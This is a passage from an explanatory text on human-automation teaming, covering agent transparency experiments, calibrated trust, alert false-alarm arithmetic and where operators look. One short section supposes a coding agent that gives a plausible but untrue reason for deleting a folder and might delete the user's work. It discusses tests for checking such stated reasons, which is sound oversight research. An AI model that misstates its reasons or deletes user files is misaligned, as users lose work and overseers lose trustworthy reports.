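A shared plan is reliable only if it is up to date. In another of Barhydt and Hansman's scenarios, an intruder that was due to turn away changed its route and turned toward the pilot. The fourth display showed the new route a minute before the turn, and on average the pilots using it maneuvered before the intruder turned. This worked because the experiment assumed a perfect data link. If the update had been lost, the display would have kept showing a route that led safely away, and the pilot would have had good reason to pay attention to something else.

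Extrapolation doesn't fail in this way because it doesn't use the plan. It reflects a turn once the turn begins, whether or not anyone announced it. For this reason Barhydt and Hansman's fourth display warned of a conflict if either method predicted one, and didn't cancel a straight-line warning just because the intruder intended to level off. This caution led to the unnecessary maneuvers above the level-off. It seems justified where a missed conflict could kill people, though a designer could reduce these maneuvers by marking which projection had set off the warning.

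Another approach is to make the aircraft that changes course responsible for avoiding conflicts. Fazlur Rahman and colleagues suggest a traffic rule under which an aircraft that isn't in conflict may not turn, climb, descend or change speed if doing so would create a conflict within the look-ahead time. The drone's software would then have to test its turn toward the landing site before making it. The rule needs good information about nearby traffic, because the drone that never detected the helicopter would have found no conflict when it tested the turn.

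People find unannounced changes hard even in simple settings. In *Nautical Collision Avoidance*, participants steered a simulated ship past another vessel, earning rewards for efficiency and losing them for collisions or close passes. In one experiment the other ship held a straight course, and in another it sometimes turned without warning. Participants had few collisions but performed worse under uncertainty.

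A person has even less information for predicting what an agent built on a language model will do. A coding agent has no heading or speed to extrapolate, so the user relies mostly on its stated plan. Lou and colleagues argue that such an agent can revise its plan faster than a person can follow. A user who read the plan at the start may still expect the agent to follow it twenty steps after the agent dropped it.

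### Comparing two projections

Two partners can agree on every fact about the present and still expect different things to happen. Suppose the operator and the software both have correct data showing that a drone has 30 percent of its charge left and one pylon to inspect. The operator expects the drone to finish the job, because the client wants the pictures and the flight home is short. The software gives more weight to the battery reserve and is about to turn the drone back. Asking both about the charge, the position or the remaining work would not reveal this difference.

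Lou and colleagues call the missing agreement "projection congruence", the degree to which a person and an AI system expect similar futures and give similar weight to competing goals. The part about goals is useful because the partners in the example agree about the flight but differ about priorities.

For the agent, the proposal calls for measuring how far ahead it projects (depth), how many alternative futures it considers (breadth) and how often it updates them (revision frequency). The drone's software might look 90 seconds ahead, compare hundreds of paths and start again several times a second. The operator might think ten minutes ahead, consider two outcomes and change their mind only when something surprises them. To compare the two, a researcher would have to collect projections from both for the same future moment, and do so repeatedly during the work, because projections that match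 at takeoff may differ by the third pylon.

Lou and colleagues also want to compare whole distributions of expected futures instead of single predictions. They don't give a formula, but a simple one is to take the lower of each outcome's probabilities in the two distributions and add these up across all outcomes.

| Where the drone will land | Operator | Software | Lower of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
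| Planned site | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Emergency site | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Back at the start | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Total | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.6 |

The operator and the software both consider the planned site most likely, but their predictions overlap by only 0.6, where 1 is complete agreement. Comparing only their top predictions would miss this difference. The software gives the emergency site a 40 percent chance, but the operator has probably made no preparations there.

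Such numbers are harder to obtain than to add up. Operators can spread 100 points over a list of outcomes, but reading the list may make them think of possibilities they had not considered. Software that plans only one path has no distribution to report. With a language-model agent, a researcher could save its state, run many copies forward and count where they end up. This would measure what the agent is likely to do rather than its stated plans. As with any measure of agreement, the researcher would also have to record what actually happened.

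The proposal includes no data and leaves the choice of measure to future research. Existing methods cover parts of it. SAGAT can be used to ask both partners the same level 3 question, although it would normally compare single answers rather than sets of probabilities. The coaching program *Socratic* also compares projections, but only of where each partner intends to go next, and its trial did not establish how closely the partners' expectations had come to match.

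## Showing the operator what the agent is doing, why, and what it expects

An operator can compare their own expectations with a drone's predictions only if the drone's software displays those predictions. Transparency means showing the operator the agent's current state, reasoning and expected outcomes during the work. In 2014, Jessie Chen and coworkers at the US Army Research Laboratory described what such a display should contain in a model called Situation awareness-based Agent Transparency (SAT). *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues, 2018) expanded the model.

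### Three levels of information

The model has one level of information for each of Endsley's three levels of awareness. At level 1, the agent shows its current state, goals and plans. Level 2 adds its reasoning and the constraints it considered. Level 3 adds the outcomes it expects, the chance of success and the uncertainty in those predictions.

Suppose the drone has 30 percent of its charge left and is flying into a headwind. Its software recommends landing at a quarry instead of the planned site.

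| Level | What the display shows | What the operator can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Recommended: land at the quarry. Charge 30 percent. Waiting for approval. | See what the drone will do next, and that it won't do it without an answer |
| 2 | The headwind has raised power use. The quarry is the only site in reach that keeps 15 percent in reserve. | Check the reasons against other information, such as a weather feed |
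| 3 | Quarry: landing in 3 minutes with 22 percent left. Planned site: landing in 7 minutes with 11 percent left, give or take 6. | Compare the two outcomes and get the chosen site ready |

An operator who sees only the first row has to trust the recommendation or work everything out again. The second row would let the operator spot a mistake about the wind. The third shows that the drone can probably reach the planned site and that only the reserve rule excludes it.

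The levels describe what is on the display, so a designer can leave one out. A review for the Australian defense department, *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact* (Bhaskara, 2017), notes that an operator with very little time may need only the proposed action and its expected result.

The 2018 version of the model adds information flowing from the person to the agent. If the operator knows that a crew is blasting in the quarry this afternoon, they could remove the quarry from the list of sites, or lower the reserve to 10 percent so that the planned site becomes acceptable. Chen and colleagues give a similar example, in which an agent plans around three constraints and the operator, who has seen intelligence reports that the agent lacks, tells it to ignore one of them. Without the level 2 display, the operator might never have learned that this constraint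 was affecting the plan.

Researchers have tested communication from the person to the agent much less than the reverse. Holder, Huang and colleagues point out in *Designing for Bi-Directional Transparency in Human-AI-Robot-Teaming* that few studies examine how information from users changes what the agent does. The experiments that Chen and colleagues used to support their model varied only what the agent showed the person.

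### The founding experiments

The Autonomous Squad Member was a simulated robot that carried supplies for an infantry squad. Participants watched a virtual landscape for threats while monitoring the robot on a display of small icons. Each participant used four versions of the display. The first showed level 1 information, the second added the main reason for the robot's current action, the third added its predictions, and the fourth added uncertainty, drawn partly as halos around icons on the map.

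Researchers tested participants' awareness with SAGAT-style questions. When the display included the predictions, participants understood the robot's reasoning and predicted its future state better than when it gave the reason alone. Neither scores on level 1 questions nor workload differed between the displays. Showing uncertainty as well brought no further benefit.

Surprisingly, predictions improved people's understanding of the reasons. This may be because an icon for "time" or "resources" means little until the display also shows how much time or fuel the robot expects to use.

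The second program, IMPACT, concerned software that helps one operator manage several uncrewed vehicles. In a 2016 experiment by Joseph Mercado and colleagues, college students received two plans for each mission, and the agent recommended one. The recommendation was sometimes wrong, so students had to decide when to follow it. The basic display described the plans. A second version added reasoning about factors such as the vehicles' speed and capabilities, and a third also included statements of uncertainty, such as "It is uncertain how fog will affect speed".

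| Information added | Correct recommendations accepted | Wrong recommendations rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | Up 11 points, to 87 percent | Up 12 points |
| Uncertainty | Up 2 points, to 89 percent | Up 14 points |

Neither addition increased workload or slowed the students down. Information about uncertainty mostly helped them reject bad plans, which makes sense because the statement about fog identifies a reason the plan could fail. In the squad experiment, participants had no recommendation to reject, so the same kind of information was less useful.

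Kimberly Stowers and colleagues repeated the experiment, but added predictions and uncertainty to the display separately. Students again performed best with everything on the display, and their workload did not rise, but they took longer to respond. The display also showed what the agent had assumed, for instance that it would find a missing man quickly. An operator can check an assumption like that more easily than a statement that the agent is unsure. Bhaskara notes that the first report of this experiment included no significance tests for these accuracy rates, and that students rated the display with uncertainty as less usable.

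The third program, RoboLeader, tested whether people become less complacent when an agent gives reasons for its recommendations. In *Agent Reasoning Transparency* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2017), participants guided a simulated three-vehicle convoy while handling other tasks, and an agent called RoboLeader sometimes recommended a new route. One group saw only the recommendation, a second also saw a reason, such as dense fog ahead, and a third saw the reason and the age of the report behind it, such as one hour. The researchers counted how often participants accepted a wrong recommendation.

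In the first experiment, participants had information about their current route but not about the alternative. The group that saw the reason accepted fewer wrong recommendations and chose better routes, with no increase in workload. The group that also saw the age of the report did about as badly as the group that saw no reason.

This experiment can't separate the effect of the amount of information from the effect of its clarity, though researchers often cite it as evidence that too much transparency is harmful. Fog reported an hour ago could since have cleared or spread. A display that added something clearer, such as the current visibility, might have helped.

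In the second experiment, participants had information about both routes, and the agent's reasons made little difference to complacency overall. An operator who can already see what is wrong with a route has less need to know why the agent chose it. Results depended more on the person, and among participants who saw reasons, those who rated themselves as less prone to complacency performed better.

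### Calibrated trust

A person's trust in an agent is calibrated when it matches how reliable the agent is in the current situation. An operator with calibrated trust accepts the drone's advice when it is right and rejects it when it is wrong. Accepting wrong advice is called misuse, and rejecting right advice is called disuse. Misuse is common when people see the advice before they have examined the problem. Chen and colleagues describe a 1997 study of flight-planning software in which 36 percent of the participants who saw a poor recommendation before exploring on their own chose it.

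Many experiments also ask people how much they trust the agent, but higher trust doesn't necessarily mean better-calibrated trust. In the first RoboLeader experiment, the two groups that accepted more wrong recommendations also reported more trust. A display that raises trust in an unreliable agent makes things worse, so which recommendations people accept and reject is a better measure than how much trust they report.

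By that measure, newer results are less encouraging than Mercado's. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024), 131 students each completed 200 missions in which software recommended one of two uncrewed vehicles. The recommendation was right 75 percent of the time. For half the missions, the display showed little more than how the software had weighted speed, fuel and the risk of discovery. For the other half, it also showed how the software had scored each vehicle, including the effects of rain and other conditions. If the software had not accounted for the rain, the chart had no rain symbol.

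With the fuller display, students accepted more correct recommendations, decided faster and reported less workload. They did not reject more wrong recommendations, even though the screen showed the evidence of each error. They became better at telling good advice from bad, but also more inclined to accept any recommendation.

Signal detection theory shows how both can be true. Let H be the share of correct recommendations that people accept and F the share of wrong ones they accept, and let z convert a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve. Sensitivity is

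d′ = z(H) − z(F)

and bias is

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

where a negative c means a tendency to agree. Suppose a fuller display raises H from 0.80 to 0.88 while F stays at 0.40. Sensitivity rises from 1.09 to 1.43, but c moves from −0.29 to −0.46. With advice that is right 75 percent of the time, overall accuracy rises from 75 to 81 percent, and people still accept four in ten wrong recommendations.

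Such a display would suit work in which rejecting good advice wastes time and accepting bad advice does little harm. It would not help prevent the mistakes that most worry the drone's operator. The 2024 paper cites several other experiments with the same pattern, and one from 2021 in which more transparency led people to reject fewer wrong recommendations.

A transparent display may lead people to check the automation less. In *The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes* (2023), more transparency did not make decisions more accurate, but participants verified the automation less often and decided faster. The paper counts this as a benefit, which is fair if the display gives people the information they would otherwise have looked up. But checking less is also how complacency begins, and the harm would appear only when the display was wrong.

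Greater transparency seems to work better than asking people to be careful. In *Calibrating Reliance on Automated Advice*, whenever participants' trust was inappropriate, the software showed them a message telling them to take their time and check the display. These messages did not improve accuracy, but greater transparency did.

### Showing uncertainty

Endsley and Debra Jones distinguish four places where uncertainty can enter a decision, according to the National Academies committee. Data may be missing, old or contradictory, as when two of the drone's sensors disagree about the wind. The software may misinterpret good data, for instance by labeling a bird's nest as a crack. Its projection of the remaining charge may be wrong, and even if the projection is good, landing at the quarry may go badly. A single figure such as "80 percent confident" combines all of these and doesn't show the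 operator what to check.

The 2024 experiment with 131 students also tested an overall confidence label. About half the students saw the label, which read either "highly confident", which they had learned meant 90 percent, or "somewhat confident", which meant 60 percent. When the label showed lower confidence, they rejected more of the wrong recommendations but also more of the right ones, and took longer to decide. Over the whole session, they did no better than students who saw no labels. The researchers had expected students to study the software's reasoning more closely and benefit more from it when confidence was lower, but found no sign of this.

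The percentages help explain the result. Advice that is right 60 percent of the time is still better than a coin toss, so a student with no other information should accept it under either label. Confidence information did help in a 2006 study of pilots dealing with ice on their aircraft, where low-confidence advice was right only 25 percent of the time and pilots could do well by rejecting it. A confidence display is most useful when it changes what the operator should do, or when it shows which part of the problem needs another look.

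Other findings are mixed. The National Academies committee cites a 2019 study in which displaying uncertainty helped people take over from an automated system but increased their workload, and several other studies in which workload did not rise. It concludes that the best way to present confidence still needs research. The founding experiments used halos, semi-transparent symbols and sentences, so their results could differ because of the format as well as the content.

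### Tests with professionals and under time pressure

Most of these participants were students, who may know too little about the work to judge an agent's reasons. In *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness, Mental Workload* (2024), van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues tested 34 ship navigators with a system that steers a vessel clear of collisions and shallow water. The navigators interpreted the system's decisions in 16 traffic situations, half of them complex, using four displays that showed different amounts of information about its decisions, planned actions, reasoning and input data.

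More transparency improved the navigators' awareness without adding to their workload. Complex traffic generally reduced awareness, but navigators still understood the system's reasoning in heavy traffic when the display gave them enough information. However, they took longer to understand the system's decisions and plans when the display included its reasoning, so the paper advises care in applications where seconds matter.

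In *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*, another study with uncrewed vehicles, participants had either 25 or 12 seconds to accept or reject the software's advice. Greater transparency improved accuracy overall but did not offset the harm done by the shorter limit.

A recent military experiment appears to be evidence against transparency. In *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation* (Vogl, Atchley and colleagues, 2025), 24 US Army aviators did four cockpit-like tasks at once, and software took over tasks when their estimated workload was too high. In half the sessions, an extra panel showed the estimated workload and the thresholds for switching automation on and off. According to the report's summary, the panel increased workload and reduced comprehension and projection. The summary recommends hiding such information by default and showing it only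 in certain phases or on request.

The averages in the same report don't fit this summary. Comprehension was indeed lower with the panel (about 0.70 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.78 without it), but projection was much higher (0.63 compared with 0.29). Scores for multitasking and monitoring the system were also better with the panel, and the pilots' questionnaire ratings of workload were almost the same (61.0 and 61.4 out of 100). Unless an error in the table explains the conflict, the case for hiding the panel is weak.

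The questions were also a poor test of whether pilots understood their situation. One projection question was how many seconds remained until the next workload prompt, which a pilot has no operational reason to know. A display can raise or lower scores on such a question without affecting anything that matters for flying.

### Why the reviews disagree

Reviews of this research range from optimistic to doubtful. In 2022, van de Merwe and coworkers reviewed 17 experiments and found that awareness and performance tended to improve with transparency. Sargent, Walter and Wickens's 2023 meta-analysis of 81 studies also supports transparency. The 2024 paper on uncrewed vehicles cites both as evidence that transparency can improve the use of automation without adding time or workload.

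In *How Machine Learning Transparency Affects Decision Making*, Rajabiyazdi (2023) found little evidence for transparency as a general principle. Of the 46 eligible experiments, 30 measured task performance, 38 trust and 12 situation awareness. Many could not be compared directly because some added one kind of information to a basic display while others added several, and one experiment's basic display might already include what another had added. Rajabiyazdi therefore grouped experiments by how many kinds of information they added. In *Meta-analysis of Automation Transparency*, Rajabiyazdi concludes from one such group of ten that we can't say transparency improves task performance on average.

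This is a statement about insufficient evidence, and it doesn't show that transparency has no effect. The number of studies could account for much of the disagreement. Suppose the average effect is 0.3 standard deviations, the true effect varies between settings with a standard deviation of 0.5, and each study measures its own effect with a standard error of 0.3. The standard error of the average over k studies is

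√((0.5² + 0.3²) / k)

In an invented example with ten studies, the 95 percent confidence interval for the average effect runs from about −0.06 to 0.66, so a reviewer could not rule out zero. With 80 studies, it runs from 0.17 to 0.43, and the same effect looks well established. But a designer wants to know what will happen in one new system, where the true effect could plausibly lie anywhere from −0.7 to 1.3 even with 80 studies. An optimistic reviewer could therefore be right about the average while a doubtful one is right about the next system. Rajabiyazdi recommends this kind of prediction interval for the same reason.

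The reviews also cover different outcomes. The 2022 review's optimistic conclusions are based largely on results for awareness, whereas Rajabiyazdi's statistical result covers only task performance. Rajabiyazdi had not yet combined the results for awareness, trust and workload, or assessed publication bias and the quality of the studies. If researchers tend to publish favorable results, all the averages are too high.

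Differences between tasks probably matter most. In Rajabiyazdi's own experiment, 24 chemical engineering students judged the condition of hydraulic parts with help from a machine-learning program. They saw graphs of how heavily the program had weighted each sensor feature, the rules it had followed, or both. There was no evidence that these explanations improved their decisions, trust or workload. Recognizing a wrong weight takes considerable expertise, whereas anyone can notice that a chart has left out the rain, even though both displays count as level 2 transparency.

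Experiments also differ in whether the agent recommends anything. Gegoff and colleagues point out that earlier studies usually paired the extra information with a recommendation, so it is hard to tell which of the two helped. Current evidence supports showing reasons and predictions to someone who has to judge an agent's proposal and has time to read them, but it doesn't support assuming that any extra panel will help.

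### Transparency and explanation

Endsley distinguishes transparency from explanation by when the operator receives the information, during the work or afterward, so the same message can serve as either. If the drone's display shows "headwind, reserve at risk" before the turn, the operator can use it to decide whether to allow the turn. An hour later, the message can only improve the operator's mental model for the next flight.

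The National Academies committee adopts this distinction but allows exceptions. An explanation can affect the decision itself when there is time to study the recommendation before acting. A planner choosing tomorrow's inspection route has time to read a page of reasons, unlike an operator with 20 seconds of safe flight left.

Researchers disagree about how much to show during the work. Endsley argues that agents that learn will change faster than people's mental models of them, so operators will depend more on live displays. Christopher Miller argues that people in demanding military work are too busy to evaluate an agent's reasoning in real time, and should get that information beforehand in training and briefings or afterward in reviews. The navigators' slower responses give Miller's argument some support, but a briefing can't cover changes that happen during the work, such as a change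 in the wind. A sensible compromise is to keep the agent's current action and expected result on display, show its reasons briefly or on request, and leave the full explanation for later.

A full account can easily be too long. MYCIN, an early medical AI program, explained its advice by listing the rules it had applied. This improved users' trust and their insight into the program, but the committee reports that critics think such traces reflect a narrow view of what makes a good explanation for people. Some critics call the longest traces "soliloquies".

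Explanations can also persuade people without informing them. The committee cites studies in which explanations with no meaningful new information increased people's reliance on a system. It also describes a form of trust based on familiar patterns, in which people may trust a system as they would a pilot because it talks like one. Language models can produce the vocabulary of almost any profession, so their vocabulary is a poor guide to whether they are right.

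### Whether the displayed reason is the real one

MYCIN's explanation listed the rules that had produced its advice. In the 2024 experiment, the rain symbol was missing from the chart because the simulated calculation had left out the rain. Both displays gave people a way to find the cause of an error. Deep learning systems don't provide a readable record of this kind. The National Academies committee compares the difficulty of explaining their decisions to the difficulty of explaining how to ride a bike.

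The reason a language-model agent gives for an action may be wrong, just as its other answers may be. The experiments on transparency can't show how often the stated reason matches what led to the action, because their designers controlled both the agent's errors and what the display showed about them.

The reason an agent gives can be true without being its real reason. Suppose a coding agent asks to delete a folder, saying it contains only temporary files. The user can open the folder and check. If the claim is true, deleting the folder may be fine whatever the agent's real reason. But the user needs to know the real reason to predict what the agent will do with the next folder. If the agent is deleting any folder above a certain size, the next one could contain the user's work.

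A developer can test a stated reason by changing the facts it refers to. They could save the agent's state, tell a copy that the folder contains original documents instead of temporary files, and see whether it still proposes to delete the folder. If it does, the decision did not depend on the files being temporary. If it doesn't, that is weaker evidence for the stated reason, because the changed wording could have affected the agent in some other way. An agent may also have two reasons, each sufficient alone, so that removing either one changes nothing.

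Such tests are too slow for a user who is waiting to approve a command. A display can instead separate the model's own account from what ordinary software has recorded, such as the files the agent opened, the commands it ran and the results of its tests. These records don't reveal why the agent acted, but they can show, for instance, that it never opened a folder it describes.

Predictions are easier to check than reasons. If the agent states before acting that a deletion will free two gigabytes and that all tests will still pass, the user can compare the prediction with the result. A record of how such predictions turned out helps the user judge how much to trust the agent, even if they never learn why it chose an action. However, a good record on small deletions is limited evidence about a large one.

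## Alerts and the guidance of attention

A display of reasons and predictions helps only an operator who is looking at it. If the operator is busy with something else, the agent needs an alert, a signal meant to draw attention to a condition such as an approaching helicopter. Alerts free the operator from watching everything, but each one interrupts other work, and many are false.

### From sensor to response

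Before a drone can warn its operator about a nearby helicopter, a receiver has to pick up the helicopter's position. The receiver may be faulty, or the helicopter may not be transmitting. The software then estimates the chance of a conflict and compares it with a threshold. If the threshold is too high, the software gives no warning of a real conflict, and if the threshold is too low, the software also warns about helicopters that will pass safely. When the estimate exceeds the threshold, the software produces a signal, perhaps a tone and a flashing symbol. Radio chatter may drown out the tone, and another window may cover the symbol.

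An operator concentrating on the camera picture can miss even a clear signal. One who notices it may mistake it for the low-battery warning. One who understands it may doubt it after a morning of false alarms, or believe it and steer the wrong way. The remedy depends on which of these failures occurred. A louder tone helps an operator who did not hear the alert, but not one who mistook it for the battery warning.

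### Hits, misses and the base rate

Signal detection theory sorts an alert system's results into four kinds. An alert about a real hazard is a hit, and silence about one is a miss. An alert without a hazard is a false alarm, and silence without a hazard is a correct rejection. The hit rate H is the share of hazards that set off an alert, and the false-alarm rate F is the share of cases without a hazard that set one off.

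The formula for people judging advice, d′ = z(H) − z(F), also gives an alert system's sensitivity, or how well it separates hazards from harmless cases. Sensitivity depends on the sensors and software, while the designer chooses the threshold for an alert. Lowering the threshold reduces missed hazards but increases false alarms, and raising it does the opposite, so reducing both at once requires better evidence.

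Even a sensitive system produces mostly false alarms when hazards are rare. Suppose one case in 1,000 is a hazard, and the system has a hit rate of 99 percent and a false-alarm rate of 5 percent. In 100,000 cases, it would detect about 99 of the 100 hazards and raise about 4,995 false alarms, so only about 2 percent of its alerts would indicate a real hazard.

| | Hazard | No hazard | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
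| Alert | 99 | 4,995 | 5,094 |
| Silence | 1 | 94,905 | 94,906 |
| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

Only 99 of the 5,094 alerts are true, or about 2 percent. Researchers call this share the positive predictive value (PPV). With p as the base rate of hazards,

PPV = pH / (pH + (1 − p)F)

For half of the alerts to be true, false alarms would have to fall from 4,995 to 99, a false-alarm rate of about 0.1 percent. Raising the threshold could achieve a PPV of one half, but with a d′ of about 3.97, the system would then catch only about 79 percent of the hazards. Keeping the hit rate at 99 percent would require a d′ of about 5.4, and therefore much better sensors or predictions.

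An alert system with a PPV of 2 percent gives about 50 false alarms for each hit, but responding to every alert is still worthwhile if missing a hazard would do more harm than 50 unneeded responses. A collision with a helicopter would do far more harm than 50 glances at a map, and probably more than 50 unneeded landings. Designers of safety systems therefore tend to set low thresholds. But this reasoning holds only if the operator responds as readily after 50 false alarms as at the start.

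The same arithmetic applies to a coding agent that asks for permission. If one command in 1,000 is harmful, and the agent asks about every harmful command and 5 percent of the rest, about 50 of every 51 requests will be for harmless commands. This helps explain why users stop reading the requests.

### Compliance and reliance

In papers from 2001 and 2004, Joachim Meyer distinguished two responses to an alert system. Compliance is acting when the alert sounds. Reliance is staying at ease when it is silent and doing other work instead of checking the raw data. Relying too much is a form of complacency. In principle, compliance should depend on the PPV, and reliance on the negative predictive value (NPV), the share of silent cases that are safe. In the example above, the PPV is 2 percent but the NPV is over 99.99 percent, so a sensible operator would check each alert before doing anything drastic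 and would not worry when the system is silent.

Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, tested whether people's compliance and reliance are independent. Thirty-two students tracked a moving target with a joystick while monitoring a deliberately hard-to-read gauge and reporting when it left its safe range. One group had no aid and another had a perfect one. The other two groups had aids that were right in 60 percent of the 80 trials, and these students knew which kind of error to expect. One aid caught all 40 failures but gave 32 false alarms, while the other gave no false alarms but missed 32 of the 40 failures.

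| | No aid | Perfect aid | Aid with false alarms | Aid with misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students' sensitivity to failures (d′) | 3.03 | 3.20 | 2.04 | 2.61 |
| Time to respond to a true alert | – | 0.41 s | 1.69 s | 0.37 s |

False alarms reduced compliance. Students whose aid gave false alarms took four times as long to respond to a true alert as those with the perfect aid. Misses reduced reliance but not compliance. Students whose aid missed failures watched the gauge themselves and caught 95 percent of the failures it missed, but their tracking got worse.

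False alarms reduced reliance too. Students with the false-alarm aid tracked badly even before any alert sounded, apparently because they were already looking at the gauge. They were also worse at detecting failures than students with no aid. Dixon and colleagues concluded that false alarms do more harm than misses.

Their design may exaggerate the difference. The false-alarm aid sounded in 72 of the 80 trials, always 5 to 12 seconds after the start, so students who looked at the gauge early were preparing for an alert that would almost certainly come. Dixon and colleagues considered this explanation but doubted it, because looking early did not make these students respond faster. Each group also had only eight students.

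Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler (2012), in *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance*, used less extreme aids that made both kinds of error. Sixty students looked for the digit 3 in blurred images, each preceded by a red cue ("threat") or a green one ("no threat"). Students complied with red cues equally whether the green ones were right 75 or 95 percent of the time. But of two groups whose green cues were right 90 percent of the time, the one whose red cues were 95 percent accurate relied on the green cues, and the one whose red cues were 75 percent accurate did not.

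Wiczorek and colleagues suggest that people may fear misses more than false alarms, so any doubt about the system makes them stop trusting it when it raises no alarm. A common explanation, that people notice false alarms more easily than misses, fits poorly here because students saw a cue in every aided trial and learned afterward whether their answer was right.

Other experiments give different results. In a 2009 experiment by Stephen Rice, in which people searched aerial photographs for weapons, each kind of error reduced both compliance and reliance. In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* (2007), Wickens and Colcombe found that more false traffic alerts in a cockpit lowered compliance but improved performance on the pilot's other task. They considered a ratio of four false alarms to one miss justified. In a dissertation on the same subject, Colcombe reported the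 opposite effect on the other task, with worse tracking and memory when the false-alarm rate was higher. The loss of compliance is the more dependable finding. The effect of false alarms on the rest of the operator's work probably depends on how long each one takes to check.

### When an aid is worse than none

In 2007, Wickens and Dixon estimated how reliable an aid has to be before it helps. They took 35 comparisons from 16 studies and scored each by whether people did significantly better or worse with the aid than without it. A line fitted to the scores crossed zero at a reliability of 70 percent (95 percent confidence interval, 63 to 77), below which an aid was more likely to hurt performance than help it.

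Rein, Masalonis and colleagues (2012), in *Separation Management*, a report for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), repeated the exercise with the size of each effect instead of its significance. From 34 comparisons in 12 studies, they obtained

effect = 7.11 × reliability − 4.64

where the effect is the difference between aided and unaided performance in standard deviations. It is zero at a reliability of 65 percent. The confidence interval runs from 39 to 72 percent, which is too wide for a design rule.

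The estimate also depends heavily on one research group. Only two of the 12 studies found any harm, the joystick experiment and another by the same group, and without them there would be no crossing point to estimate. Results also differed greatly at similar levels of reliability. In the joystick experiment, the 60 percent reliable aid that gave false alarms lowered performance by more than two standard deviations, whereas a 67 percent reliable aid in a visual search task raised it by about three.

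Reliability is a misleading measure for rare hazards because it also counts the times a system is correctly silent. The system whose alerts are true 2 percent of the time is 95 percent reliable, and a system that never gave an alert would be 99.9 percent reliable. Rein and colleagues had this problem with a tool that predicts conflicts between aircraft. Its reliability was above the confidence interval when they counted a large set of aircraft pairs it had correctly left unflagged, and below the interval when they counted none. They also tried positive predictive value (PPV), which means more to a controller, but found no reliable link between it and the benefit of an aid.

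Bartlett and McCarley report in *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection* that aids that were 85 or 96 percent reliable improved people's detection of signals, but that recent studies have found people with an aid fall well short of the best possible performance. The students who searched for the digit 3 would have done better by simply following the cues. The better cues had a d′ of 3.03 by themselves, while the students who used them reached 2.39 at most.

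### Alerts in real control rooms

If false alarms lower compliance, people who hear mostly false alarms may eventually ignore a true one. This "cry wolf" effect occurs readily in laboratory experiments where people have only the alert to go on. In these experiments, the share of alerts people respond to often roughly matches the share that are true, and some people ignore nearly all alerts once fewer than about 40 percent are true.

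Air traffic controllers seem to behave differently. The FAA asked for a study of its alerts after several incidents in which controllers appeared not to have responded properly. *Human Factors Analysis of Safety Alerts in Air Traffic Control* (Allendoerfer, Friedman-Berg and Pai, 2007) examined recordings of 607 conflict alerts, which warn that two aircraft are about to come too close. Controllers did not respond to 62 percent of the alerts at en route centers and 44 percent at facilities near airports. None of the unanswered alerts involved an operational error.

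When controllers responded to a conflict, they acted before the alert 67 percent of the time. About a third of the alerts were so brief that the problem must already have been solved or disappeared by itself. Allendoerfer and colleagues estimated that 81 to 87 percent of the alerts were nuisance alerts, which are valid under the system's rules but give the controller no useful information.

A controller's lack of response is therefore poor evidence of a missed alert. But the unanswered alerts in this sample were all harmless, so they can't show how controllers respond to alerts they need. Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, tested this more directly with radar data on 497 conflict alerts from five facilities. Of these, 47 percent were false. Facilities with a higher share of false alerts did not have more late or missing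 responses to true ones, or more cases of aircraft coming too close. Five facilities are too few to rule out a modest effect, but a strong one should have been visible.

This is probably because controllers watch the traffic themselves and often notice a conflict developing before the software detects it. For them, the alert is a second opinion. The drone's operator can see the helicopter only through the software, so their position is more like that of the people in the laboratory.

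*The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers' situation awareness* (2024) examined a system for upper airspace in West Africa that gave 315 short-term conflict alerts in 11 months. Experts judged 313 of them (99.4 percent) false. Controllers also had other tools that accurately anticipated conflicts. Two true alerts were too few to tell from the controllers' response rate whether they would still react to a true one.

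### Where people look

An alert on a screen also has to compete with everything else the operator could look at. The SEEV model predicts where people look from four factors: salience, effort, expectancy and value. Wickens, Hooey and colleagues (2009), in *Identifying Black Swans in NextGen*, explain that the factors add up, with effort counting against a location. In symbols, the attraction of a location is

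A = sS − fEf + xEx + vV

where the small letters are weights. Salience (S) is how much the location stands out. Effort (Ef) grows with the distance the eyes or head have to move. Expectancy (Ex) is how often something changes there, and value (V) is how much that information matters to the operator's tasks.

Suppose the drone's operator has a camera picture in front and an airspace display on a side monitor, and all the weights are 1. The scores below are invented, and the last column assumes that people look at each one in proportion to its attraction.

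| | S | Ef | Ex | V | Attraction | Share of looks at airspace display |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera picture | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 1.8 | – |
| Airspace display | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 28% |
| The same, flashing | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 1.4 | 44% |
| The same, next to the camera picture | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 38% |

The airspace display matters more than the camera picture, but the operator neglects it because it is off to the side and rarely changes. Making the display flash helps most, but only while it is flashing. Moving it closer to the center of the operator's view gives much of the same benefit all the time, without interrupting the operator.

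Wickens, Sebok and Bzostek report that the model's predictions of where pilots would look in a realistic Boeing 747 simulator had a correlation of 0.85 with where they actually looked. A later version also predicts whether people will notice an event, and counts the event as missed if the simulated eyes don't reach it within 7.5 seconds.

Wickens, Hooey and colleagues compared this version with results from 25 simulator studies of unexpected events, such as another aircraft on the runway or a warning light in the cockpit. On average, pilots missed 32 percent of these events. Expectancy made a large difference for events outside the window but none for events inside the cockpit. Outside the window, pilots missed 50 percent of events that came as a complete surprise, but 23 percent when something had already gone wrong earlier in the experiment.

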